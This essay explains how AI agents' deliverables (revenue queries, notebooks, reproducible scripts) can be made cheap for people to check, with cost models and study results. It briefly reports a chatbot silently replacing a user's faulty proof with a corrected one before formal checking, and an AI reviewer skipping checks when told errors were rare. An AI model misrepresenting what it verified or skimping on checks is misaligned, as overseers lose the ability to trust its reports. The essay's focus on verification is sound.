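# Designing AI agents' deliverables so that they are cheap to check

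## From a bare answer to a deliverable that can be checked

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by searching files, writing code and querying databases, and then hands over a result. This result is its deliverable, and may be a single figure, a spreadsheet, a written report or a dataset. The log of searches, queries and failed attempts behind it is separate, and the recipient may never see it.

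The checker is the person who then has to decide whether to rely on the deliverable, for example by putting the figure in a board paper, sending the report or loading the dataset. Checking means reaching a justified decision about whether the deliverable is right, and the time, skill and access to data this takes depend heavily on the deliverable's form. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines verification similarly, as whether an agent's deliverables "expose sufficient structure and evidence for humans to accurately judge correctness".

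The bare answer is at the low end of that scale. It comes with nothing that would let the checker test it without redoing the work.

### One question about net revenue

Hamel Husain, a data scientist who advises companies on how to evaluate their AI products, gives an example in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026). Almost every company he works with builds an internal agent that answers business questions from the company's databases. In his example, a user asks for Product A's net revenue last quarter, and the agent replies only that it was $4.21M. The user can either believe this or find the right tables, write a query and work out the number independently.

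To design something better, Husain wrote down how he validates a metric himself. He compares the figure with a vetted dashboard or a colleague's earlier analysis. He checks exactly how the metric is defined, because "net revenue" can include or exclude returns and discounts. He looks at a related number that ought to move with it, such as units sold, and breaks the total down by region or period to see whether anything looks odd. If the number matters, he reads the query, alters it and runs it again. He flags whatever he cannot confirm.

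The redesigned agent still leads with $4.21M. Below that, the reply cites the vetted analysis that the agent adapted and the colleague who wrote it. It defines the figure as gross revenue minus returns minus discounts, notes that this matches the company's official definition, and marks two items as doubtful. A link opens a notebook, a document that combines text, code and the code's output. The notebook contains a short query in SQL, the standard language for databases, that adds up gross minus returns minus discounts over every order line for Product A in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2025 and returns 4,210,442. A second query splits the sum by region into $1.74M in the West, $1.16M in the Central region, $0.89M in the East and $0.42M abroad, which add up to $4.21M.

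The notebook ends with what the agent could not verify. The returns table has no rows for the quarter because the returns have not loaded yet, so the $0.7M the agent subtracted is an estimate. Of the 12,480 customers, 183 appear in the billing system but not in the customer database, so the owner of $61,540 in revenue is uncertain.

The estimated returns are a much larger source of doubt than the unmatched customers. They equal about a sixth of the answer, and if the true figure were $0.9M, net revenue would be nearer $4.0M. The unmatched customers account for about 1.5% of the total, and the doubt there is mainly about who paid. A checker who sees both problems can ask the finance team about returns and leave the customers for later. A checker who sees only the bare answer would not know that either problem exists.

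Husain calls the design far from perfect, and it does have gaps. No cell compares the $4.21M with a total that finance has already published, although that comparison comes first on his own list; the agent checks only the definition against a trusted source. The notebook does not show how the agent estimated the $0.7M. The query for unmatched customers, as printed, has no condition on product or quarter, so it would pull invoices for everything the company sells. But a reader can find these problems in a few minutes from the notebook alone, which is the purpose of delivering it. Husain argues from consulting experience and gives no timings.

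In *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe an agent of this kind that the company uses to work with 70,000 datasets on a platform with more than 3,500 internal users. It summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the results of the queries it ran. Showing the query only sometimes makes an answer easy to check. One example query runs to more than 180 lines, and they concede that it is hard to tell from reading it whether it joins the right tables. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures on how often employees follow the links.

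### Checking, redoing and trusting

A checker who distrusts the $4.21M can compute net revenue from scratch and compare. This gives strong evidence, and auditors do it too. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, lists "reperformance", the independent execution of a procedure that company staff originally carried out. It lists this separately from "recalculation", which only tests the arithmetic. But redoing the whole task takes about as much work as doing it the first time, which leaves little reason to give it to an agent.

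For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. An AI system reports that there is a route from entrance to exit. If it outputs only "yes", the person has to solve the maze, accept the answer blindly or ignore it. If it also draws the route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall shows that the argument for "yes" is bad, but another route may still exist.

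Fok and Weld argue that an account of how a system reached its answer is often useless for checking that answer. For example, a model that labels a review as negative may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still cannot tell from the highlights whether the label is correct. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no such gain could be attributed to the explanation. They did the sorting themselves, after the outcomes had been published, so it supports the idea without proving it. For the revenue agent, this suggests that a paragraph on how carefully it searched would help a reader check its answer much less than the query does.

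The remaining shortcut is to trust the agent because it usually gets things right. Current data agents are not reliable enough for this, at least on hard tasks. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food delivery company with a data warehouse of 235 tables and gave 14 models 210 tasks whose true answers were known from the simulation. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 points out of 100 on 34.8% of the tasks. The team works for TextQL, a data agent company, and chose tasks well beyond a routine revenue query, so the rate on everyday questions is presumably higher. But even if an agent is right nine times in ten, the checker can't tell from that rate whether a particular answer is correct.

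An agent may interpret the same question differently when asked again. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an internal agent at a large online marketplace 50 business questions, three times each. With the stronger of two models, the agent changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the question on 41 of the 50.

Reputation still has some value. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who uses the work of a company's specialist considers that person's qualifications and standing, and needs more persuasive evidence when the specialist is less skilled. But the auditor must still evaluate the specialist's data, significant assumptions and methods. Under the same standard, asking company staff is not sufficient evidence by itself, and asking an agent whether it is sure seems, if anything, to be weaker evidence.

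### Claim, artefact and verdict

In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, a paper on AI-produced research, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose terms for describing what a successful check confirms. These terms also apply to business figures with little change. The claim is what someone asserts. The artefact is what a person or program runs or inspects to test the claim. The verdict is the result of that test, such as "proof accepted", "p < 0.05" or a number from a database.

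This can go wrong in two places. The tool may compute the wrong verdict from the artefact, though that is unlikely with a well-tested database, statistics package or proof checker. The artefact may also fail to match the claim, so that the tool tests something other than what was asserted. No tool closes this claim-to-artefact gap, because a tool works only on what it receives.

In Husain's example, the claim is that net revenue for Product A last quarter was $4.21M, the artefact is the short query, and the verdict is 4,210,442. The checker can rely on the database to add up a column. But if the agent had left "minus returns" out of the query, it would still run without an error and return about $4.91M every time, a correct total for a quantity nobody asked for. "Last quarter" carries the same risk, because the agent took it to mean a fiscal quarter, and a manager who thinks in calendar quarters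 may have meant different months.

Eigner and colleagues took the problem from mathematics, where it is easiest to see. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The chatbot produced a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance of the corrected proof does not support the argument the user had written.

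With business data, the mismatch can hide behind a figure that looks fine. One question in the study by Kolli and colleagues asked for a comparison of first-quarter revenue with the year before. In a representative run, the agent's headline numbers came within about 0.3% of the reference answer, but it took them from a table other than the one finance prescribes and skipped the breakdown that would explain why revenue moved. The stronger model used a table that was not the official source in 15 of 30 finance runs. A number within 0.3% is good enough for many purposes, but two tables that agree this quarter may differ next quarter, and the reader would have no warning. The researchers found the wrong table because they had the full log of each run. If the agent names its source table in the deliverable, a checker without the log can find the error too.

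People make this mistake too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audits two widely used test sets that pair each English question with a reference query written as the correct answer. Tomitsuka and colleagues report errors in 52.8% of the examples in one set and 62.8% of the published reference queries in the other, most often because the annotators had misread the data or the structure of the database. So a query written by a competent person, or one that matches it, may still fail to answer the question.

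The most portable technique that Eigner and colleagues suggest for narrowing the gap is to read the artefact back literally, as a sentence, and compare it with the claim. For the revenue query, this gives "the sum of gross minus returns minus discounts, over all order lines for Product A in fiscal Q4 2025". Anyone who knows what the company means by net revenue can compare that with the request, even if they can't read SQL. But the sentence must be accurate, and if the agent writes it, the agent can repeat its own misreading. Another technique is to change one element and run the test again. For example, getting the same total after removing the condition on the quarter would show that the condition had no effect.

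When a claim has two plausible readings, they test both. Their example is the claim that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. Software can check each reading, but only the person who made the claim can say which one was meant. They also warn that two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other, so agreement is not evidence that the right claim was tested. So far they have run only part of the proposal, on two short claims, and have not measured how many mismatches it catches or how much human time it takes.

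### What the checker wants to know

A checker may have any of three questions about the redesigned revenue answer, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

*Does the result follow from the stated inputs?* The checker takes the order lines and the definition as given, and only has to rerun the query to see whether they produce 4,210,442 and whether the reply reports that number correctly.

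*Are the inputs right?* Re-running the analysis cannot answer this, because the same faulty data produce the same faulty total. The missing returns are one example, and Xu and colleagues describe another. An employee asked their agent why usage of a feature had dipped in December, and the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun on 13 November 2025. Even a correct query over those logs would have shown a drop in usage, though the fault accounted for some or all of it.

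*Was this the right question?* This question covers the claim-to-artefact gap and the wider problem of requests that don't match the decision they are meant to inform. For example, a person can ask for net revenue and get the correct figure when their decision depends on profit. Agents often fill such gaps with default assumptions. The agent at OpenAI asks for clarification when a request is vague. If someone asks about business growth without giving dates and doesn't respond to the request for clarification, it may assume the last seven or 30 days, which is reasonable if the reply states that assumption.

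The checkable forms described in the following sections help with different checks. Scripts and notebooks that the checker can rerun show whether a result follows from its inputs, and live spreadsheet formulas do the same cell by cell. Numbers in a text that link back to their data show that the printed figure is the computed one. A machine-checkable proof establishes, with more certainty than any of these, that a conclusion follows from its formal premises. Quoted passages show whether a source contains what a report attributes to it, and single claims linked to evidence let the checker judge the support for one statement at a time. Both also show the checker the source, so that the checker can judge whether to believe it. Row-level records of origin help the checker judge whether the inputs are right, because they trace each value to where it came from. Control totals help with the same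 question by comparing the data with a sum or count that someone knows independently.

No format alone can establish whether the agent answered the right question. A deliverable can state its definition, dates and assumptions where the checker will see them, as Husain's does, but someone who knows what the number is for still has to read them.

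## What checking costs and when it pays

A manager who receives the $4.21M revenue figure with its query attached still has to spend time checking it. How much time depends on the form of the deliverable. Whether the check is worth that time also depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a wrong figure would cause.

### Where the time goes

The checker has to find the evidence, understand it, compare it with the claim and decide whether to rely on the result. If the reply gives only the figure, $4.21M, finding the evidence can take longer than the other three steps combined, because the checker must learn which revenue table is the official one and get access to it. If the reply includes the query, the checker can open it with a click and spends most of the effort understanding what the SQL adds up. The checker then compares "gross minus returns minus discounts" with the company's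 own definition, and decides whether a figure that depends on estimated returns is acceptable in a board paper. A good format can greatly shorten the first three steps, but it helps little with the decision.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that much of the effort of checking comes from prose. A scientist writing a paper has something like a graph in mind, in which each claim is linked to its evidence and assumptions. Writing the paper flattens the graph into a sequence that reads well, and each reader who wants to test a claim must rebuild the links. A scientist who records the links does that work once and spares every later checker from repeating it. Likewise, if five colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out which table is behind which number in an agent's report, they spend 100 minutes recovering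 links that the agent had when it wrote the report.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a file that connects claims, evidence and assumptions so that a reviewer can pick one claim and inspect only what supports it. Ma has built a prototype, but the hypothesis that it saves checking time is still untested. A blueprint can break an argument up badly, and a dishonest author can fabricate one.

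People already do this rebuilding by hand. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, held between July and October 2023. A sales and marketing lead kept getting error pages when opening the sources an AI tool had cited. The answer seemed right, but the lead still had to do fresh research to defend it. At a legal practice, a librarian confirmed with the official gazette and the government printers that legislation was current, and a partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point. Tools have improved since 2023, and the interviews include no timings of this work. But when the cited links are dead, the checker has to do the same search whether the answer is right or wrong.

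The effort of checking also depends on who does it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, note that an expert may assess a claim in minutes that would take a novice days. One trainer in the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews said that outside your own area, "you cannot review it, you cannot check". Length is a poor guide to the effort needed, since a brief reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

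### A model in minutes

Suppose a deliverable is wrong with probability *p*. A check takes *v* minutes and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. Repairing a caught error takes *r* minutes, and a missed error costs *L* minutes later on. Without a check, the expected cost of errors is *p·L*. With one, the checker spends *v* minutes for certain, plus *p·d·r* on expected repairs and *p·(1 − d)·L* on errors that slip through. The check pays when

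*p·d·(L − r) > v*.

Suppose an agent is wrong one time in ten and a check catches 80% of its errors. A missed error wastes 600 minutes, and repairing a caught one takes 20. Before counting its own time, the check saves an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × (600 − 20) = 46.4 minutes, so a 15-minute check is worth doing and a 120-minute redo of the task is not. If giving the agent the task takes 5 minutes, the expected totals are as follows.

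| Minutes per task | Delegating | Checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| 15-minute check | 5 | 15 | 1.6 | 12 | 33.6 |
| 120-minute redo | 5 | 120 | 1.6 | 12 | 138.6 |

The last row is for a redo that also catches 80% of errors. Even if the redo caught all of them, the total would be 127 minutes, more than the 120 it takes to do the task by hand. The short check is possible only if the deliverable supports it. With a bare answer, the checker can only redo the work or trust the answer, and on these numbers trusting it is the sensible choice.

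A short check also makes more work worth delegating. Suppose a person doing the task by hand makes no mistakes. Delegating and trusting the answer is then better than doing the work by hand only if the loss from a missed error is under 1,150 minutes, or about 19 hours. With the 15-minute check, delegating is better as long as that loss is under 4,920 minutes, or 82 hours.

According to Baudin (2017), the quality-control theorist W. Edwards Deming applied this reasoning to factories in 1986, proposing that they inspect nothing on one side of a tipping point and every item on the other. In the example above, the 15-minute check becomes worthwhile when the agent's error rate passes about 3.2%, while the redo becomes worthwhile only above about 26%.

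Real checks vary in length, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) includes this in a similar model. The chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent checking. If finding an error takes *k* minutes on average, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate *p* is above *p\** = *k*/(*L − r*), and the best checking time is *k*·ln(*p/p\**). With *k* = 5, *L* = 600 and *r* = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%, and the best check for an agent with a 10% error rate lasts about 12 minutes.

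In this model, a better agent mostly makes the work faster, while a deliverable that is easier to check makes it both faster and more accurate. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best check shrinks from 12 minutes to under a minute, but the share of deliverables that go out wrong stays at 0.85%, because the checker uses the whole improvement to save time. If the error rate stays at 10% and the time it takes to find an error halves, the best check falls to about 8 minutes and the share that goes out wrong falls to 0.42%. The model assumes that the checker knows the error rate and adjusts the effort smoothly, but when Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, 96% of the reviews checked either everything or nothing.

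OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, gives some idea of how long checking takes on larger jobs. Experts said a task took them 404 minutes on average, and graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its deliverable to the expert's only 39% of the time. If a person reviews every deliverable and redoes the ones that fall short, the speedup drops to 1.12 times, and with the older GPT-4o the whole process takes longer than working without AI. Today's models would need fewer redos, but review time would still limit the gain. Lijo calculates that with 109 minutes of review per output, even an instant and flawless agent could speed up this work at most 3.7 times.

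### What the model leaves out

The checker rarely knows *p*, and a wrong guess can let errors through. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer could look up figures from company filings before it passed a financial brief. The drafts contained a wrong figure 30% of the time. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Lijo cautions that this is not direct evidence about people. Measuring *p* takes a lot of checking. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%, someone must audit 352 deliverables of the same kind and find no errors.

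Errors also come in groups. If an agent uses the wrong revenue table in 40 monthly reports, a check that finds the mistake in one report exposes it in all 40, so the check is worth far more than the formula suggests. But a checker that shares the agent's misreading will miss the mistake in every report. This is why Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut.

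Checkers also get tired. If a checker at the end of a long batch catches only 20% of errors instead of 80%, the benefit of the 15-minute check drops from 46.4 minutes to 11.6, which is less than the time the check takes.

Finally, the person who checks often doesn't bear the loss from a missed error. Suppose the company loses 600 minutes to such an error but the employee loses only 60. The check is still worth 46.4 minutes to the company, but only 3.2 to the employee, who will reasonably skip it if it takes 15 minutes. If it takes 3 minutes, it is worthwhile for both. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a formal model. In the model, a small difference in how well workers spot errors can tip some of them from careful checking to none, and the employer can end up worse off than without AI even though every worker acts rationally.

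### Is checking easier than doing?

The usual case for delegating to agents is that an agent produces work very cheaply, that checking the work is much easier than producing it, and that the check catches the errors that matter. A person who delegates and then checks would therefore get work of the same quality in less time.

Production is clearly cheap for tasks done on a computer. Catalini and colleagues base their economic model on the contrast between the falling cost of production and the cost of verification, which stays high because checking takes human time and experience. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people could check the output in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, the gap between the two costs widens, and companies are tempted to use work that is too expensive to check.

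Whether checking is easier than doing the work depends on the task. Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the standard examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking someone else's data-processing program takes about as much work as writing one. Some things take longer to check than to produce, such as the facts in an essay or the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy. The essay is mainly about which tasks AI systems can be trained on, and it gives examples, not measurements. The data-processing example is the worrying one for a manager checking an agent's spreadsheet, because much office work is similar.

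A quick check may also miss the errors that matter. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team of engineers years. A layperson can see whether photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords securely. The check is easy because it tests only part of what it means for the site to be built properly. Even a quick and thorough check helps only if someone carries it out, and whether people do is an empirical question for a later section.

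So the argument holds for only some deliverables, and whether it holds can depend on the format. A completed Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, whatever form it arrives in, because the puzzle's rules provide the test. The $4.21M figure has no such built-in test, so as a bare answer it takes about as long to check as to compute. Including the query, the definition and the regional breakdown makes it quicker to check than to compute.

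Someone has to do the work that makes checking easier. Wei notes that people can do it in advance, for example by preparing an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program. For business figures, the equivalents are a vetted dashboard and an official definition of net revenue, which staff prepare once and can then use for every later check. The agent can also supply evidence itself with almost no human effort, though that evidence can repeat the agent's own misreading.

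A deliverable's format can reduce checking time only to a limited extent. If understanding a program takes as long as writing it, handing over the program saves little time, and a few test cases with known answers would help more. Testing a diet takes years regardless of how the agent presents it, and a later section covers such work.

### How much of the output needs review

Some items in a report or dataset are more likely to be wrong than others, and a checker who knew which ones could concentrate on them. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how much review this would save in the kind of document work regulated financial firms do, such as extracting terms from fund documents or reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions.

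Ahuja ran four models on six such workflows in three set-ups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage for each item, stated its confidence and declined to answer where the document gave no basis. In the third, it did all this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja calculated what share of the items a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with those with the lowest confidence, to leave at most 1% wrong. Ahuja set the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

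| Set-up | Share to review | Error limit held | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| The same, plus a self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

The fall from 100% to 49% overstates the benefit of stated confidence. The plain tool got about 96% of the items right, and it needs full review only because it gives the reviewer nothing to sort by. A reviewer who checked three quarters of its items at random, and caught every error among them, would also leave about 1% wrong. Compared with that, stated confidence reduces the review by about a third. It is also a weak signal of which items are right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 when the tool also cited sources, and only 0.52 for summaries of real filings.

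Ahuja did not time human reviewers, and most of the documents were synthetic. The 49% comes from the confidence scores alone. Citations should make each inspected item quicker to check, but Ahuja did not measure this. A later section reports times per claim.

### Verification debt

People use some work that nobody has checked. Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" for the checking that someone still has to do before others can rely on a result. The debt can exist even if the result is correct. An unchecked idea creates no debt until someone stops treating it as provisional and bases a later claim or decision on it.

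Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, uses the same term for software, according to LeadDev. People come to understand code as they write it, but when a machine writes it, the reviewer has to build that understanding afterwards. A similar idea is applied to whole companies in Murray, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, where Catalini compares unverified AI output to technical debt, the later work created by shortcuts in software. He expects companies to face the consequences eventually.

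In the model above, the debt appears as a growing *L*. If the finance team bases a forecast on the $4.21M and a department sets its hiring budget from the forecast, a late correction to the returns means revising the figure, the forecast and the budget. The check is worth more before the first use than after the third, when the damage may already be done.

Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that trying to check everything would bring research to a halt. They propose "decision gates", points at which a named person either checks the results that the next step depends on or openly accepts the risk. They have not yet tested the proposal. For the revenue figure, the obvious gate is just before the board paper goes out, when someone either gets the actual returns from finance or prints the figure as an estimate.

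## Scripts and notebooks that can be run again

When an agent computes a figure with code, it can deliver the code and data along with the figure. The checker can then re-run the code on that data to see whether it produces the same figure. Re-running takes little skill if the agent has packaged the code well, and it tests whether the result follows from the stated inputs.

### What a re-run shows

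Suppose an agent reports that Product A took 4.3 days on average to reach customers in September. If the checker runs the agent's script on the same order file and it prints 4.3, the agent didn't mistype the figure or take it from another calculation. But, as with the revenue query, rerunning the script wouldn't reveal a mistake in its code, because it would print the same 4.3 every time.

A result can pass a re-run and still fail other tests, which take more work. The checker can write new code from the agent's description of its method and apply it to the same orders, which can expose a coding mistake. Replication tests whether the finding holds in new data, such as October's orders. A robustness test keeps the data but changes a reasonable choice, such as taking the median instead of the mean. A later section covers analysts who make different reasonable choices.

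Papers use the word "reproduction" for different things. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for rerunning the materials that a paper's authors released. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an AI agent reading a published paper and writing its own code to recover the results.

A re-run doesn't always give exactly the same digits. Training a machine-learning model, for example, involves chance, and two honest runs can differ slightly. Wang and colleagues write the result of a run as

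*Y* = *μ* + *D* + *ε*,

where *μ* is the average result of doing the analysis exactly as specified, *D* is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and *ε* is random variation. Repeating the run many times averages out *ε* but leaves *D* unchanged. A script that uses the wrong table will be wrong by the same amount on the hundredth run.

Five people ran each experiment independently to determine how close a new result must be to count as a match. It matches if it lies within a margin around the mean of their five results. The margin is 2.78·*s*·√(1 + 1/5) or 1% of the mean, whichever is larger, where *s* is the standard deviation of the five results. For example, if the five runs give accuracies of 80.1, 80.4, 79.8, 80.6 and 80.1, the mean is 80.2 and the margin is about 0.94, so a new result should be between about 79.3 and 81.1. A result of 82 would fail even though it looks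 better, because the new run probably did something different. An ordinary revenue query has practically no random variation, so if its total changes, either the data or the code has changed.

### Why a notebook can show the wrong number

A notebook divides its code into cells and displays each cell's output beneath it. This makes the notebook easy to read, but the displayed output may differ from what the code would produce if it were run now.

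In Jupyter, the most widely used notebook system, a person or agent can run cells in any order and as often as they like. The program keeps every variable in memory between runs, including variables from cells that have since been deleted. These leftover variables are known as hidden state.

Suppose one notebook cell loads the orders, a second converts delivery times from hours to days by dividing by 24, and a third computes the average. If the agent runs the second cell twice, it divides by 24 twice, and the average falls from 4.3 days to 0.18. Most readers would notice that. But suppose the agent also ran a cell that removed all overseas orders, then deleted that cell. The overseas orders are still missing from memory, so the notebook shows 4.3 days, while running the remaining code from the start would give 4.9. A checker who reads every line would find nothing that removes the overseas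 orders.

de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026), in *Plainbook*, call execution in any order a leading cause of failed re-runs, citing a large study of Jupyter notebooks. Changed data can have the same effect without any mistake in the order. A notebook file stores its outputs, so if someone updates the order file in November, the notebook still displays October's average until somebody runs it again.

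The simplest remedy is to clear the memory, run every cell from top to bottom and save the notebook with the output of that run. The agent should do this just before delivery, and the checker can repeat it with a click or two if the data and software are available. Some notebook systems instead prevent hidden state. Marimo tracks which cells depend on which variables and removes a variable when someone deletes the cell that created it. Plainbook stores the state of memory after each cell, so each cell always starts from what the cells above it produced. Neither approach protects data outside the notebook. In de Alfaro and colleagues' example, a cell adds a student to a database, so running it twice adds two students.

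### What the agent has to deliver

A script without its surroundings often fails to run, or runs and gives something else. Six additions prevent most of this.

The first is a fixed copy of the data, or a query against a dated snapshot. Without it, a different result may only mean that the database has changed. Liu and colleagues had this problem with SEER, a large US cancer registry, when their agent tried to recover 2,190 separate results from 20 published papers. It recovered 77.4%. Of the 420 it missed outright, 251 were missed because data were unavailable or appeared to have changed since publication. From April 2022, for example, the standard release no longer included Detroit, so the team had to use an older supplement that did.

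The agent should also list the exact version of each software package, because a newer version may fail to run the code or may handle missing values differently. In one case from Wang and colleagues, an AI agent could not run any of six image-recognition experiments because it failed to install a compatible set of packages. A later session that had the right versions and installation steps ran all six without changing the code.

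If the analysis uses random numbers, it needs a seed, the starting value from which the computer generates them. The same seed and software normally give the same random numbers. Without a seed, a checker who gets 4.4 where the report has 4.3 can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or a mistake.

Running the notebook from top to bottom in a fresh session prevents the hidden state described above. Saving an intermediate table after each main step lets the checker see where a figure went wrong, such as the step where 900 orders disappeared.

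Finally, the code should print the reported number in the same form as in the report. Otherwise the checker has to guess how to get from the output to that number. Wang and colleagues describe a paper whose released code lacked the step that turned several measurements into the published score. An AI agent added four distances and reported 60, but the paper had averaged them to get 15.

The following script for the delivery question meets almost none of these conditions. The report also gives a 95% interval, which shows how much the average might vary by chance. The script estimates this interval by repeatedly sampling the orders at random.

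```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("exports/latest.csv")
a = df[df["product"] == "A"].dropna()
days = a["days"]
means = [np.random.choice(days, len(days)).mean() for _ in range(2000)]
days.mean(), np.percentile(means, [2.5, 97.5])
# Report: 4.3 days on average (95% interval 4.1 to 4.6)
```

"latest.csv" will hold different orders next month, and the code doesn't restrict them to September. The random draws have no seed. `dropna()` discards every order with a blank in any column, which might include orders without a discount code. The last line would display its values in a notebook but prints nothing in a script. The figures in the comment are typed by hand.

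This version does the same job:

```python
# Python 3.12.4; requirements.txt pins numpy==2.2.3 and pandas==2.2.3
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

source = Path("data/orders_2026-10-01.csv")
digest = hashlib.sha256(source.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
assert digest.startswith("9f2c41ab"), "The data file has changed"

orders = pd.read_csv(source)
in_september = orders["ordered"].str.startswith("2026-09")
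chosen = orders[(orders["product"] == "A") & in_september]
delivered = chosen.dropna(subset=["days"])
delivered.to_csv("delivered_orders.csv", index=False)
print(f"{len(chosen)} orders, {len(chosen) - len(delivered)} "
      "left out because they have no delivery time")

rng = np.random.default_rng(7)
days = delivered["days"].to_numpy()
means = [rng.choice(days, len(days)).mean() for _ in range(2000)]
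low, high = np.percentile(means, [2.5, 97.5])
print(f"Average delivery time: {days.mean():.1f} days "
      f"(95% interval {low:.1f} to {high:.1f})")
```

The script first computes a hash of the data file and stops if the file has changed. It saves the orders it used, sets a random seed and prints the sentence that goes into the report.

It also has a flaw that re-running it would not reveal. The data file dates from 1 October, when many orders from the last days of September had not arrived yet. The script leaves these orders out because they have no delivery time. They are disproportionately the slow ones, so the true average is probably longer than the printed one. But the script prints how many orders it left out, and a checker who sees that 400 of 3,000 are missing has a reason to ask why.

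Wang and colleagues had an AI agent turn each paper's released code into a package with repaired code, installation instructions, a launch script for each experiment, and a guide that explained the settings and any changes. Other agents then tried to reproduce the results from either the original release or the package. Averaged over four models, the success rate was 76.4% with the original release and 92.6% with the package. For 12 of the papers, they also removed one part of the package at a time.

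| What the agent received | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Original released code | 73.9% |
| Code, scripts and logs left over from an earlier attempt | 81.2% |
| Full package | 93.0% |
| Package without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Package without the installation instructions | 88.5% |
| Package without the guide | 89.2% |
| Package without the launch scripts | 89.9% |

No single part accounts for most of the gain, partly because an agent can often work out a missing part from the others. The order of the last four rows may not mean much, because the differences between them come from one round with one model. Leftovers from an earlier attempt closed less than half of the gap to the full package, so an agent that delivers its whole working folder is helping less than it may seem.

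### What people look at when they check

A package that runs still has to make sense to the person who runs it. For an early study of this, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 analysts at a large software company check answers from Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data analysis tool. The analysts received the tool's plain-language explanation, its code, the original data, and a table and summary charts for each intermediate step. They could sort and filter the tables. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on answers that contained an error.

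In 41 of the 52 cases, the analyst began with the procedure, reading the explanation or code to learn what the AI had done. Analysts relied more on the data once something looked wrong. They turned mainly to the data on 17 of the 31 occasions when they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed an error. For example, when a task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, one analyst noticed that the code ignored the separate brand name "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table to see which products it had missed.

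Even while following the procedure, analysts usually had a table open beside it. They used the intermediate tables about as often as the original data and the final result. An agent that delivers only code or only a results table therefore leaves out much of what people use to check its work. A better deliverable starts with a short description of the steps, with the code for each step beneath it and the resulting table one click away. It also includes the original data in a form that the checker can filter.

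The agent also needs to explain where each table came from. One analyst who could not fully follow the code went back to the original data because they were unsure how the AI had made the intermediate tables. Another ignored the summary charts for a similar reason. An analyst who had never used Python was still able to check the steps by working them out in SQL and comparing them with the explanation and the comments in the code.

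Reading the procedure can also mislead a checker. In one task, the question was how many items bought in November were later returned. The person asking wanted the number of different products, but the AI counted units. One analyst looked through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and so repeated the AI's misreading and approved the result when it matched. To avoid this, a checker can write down what the question means and roughly what answer to expect before opening the code.

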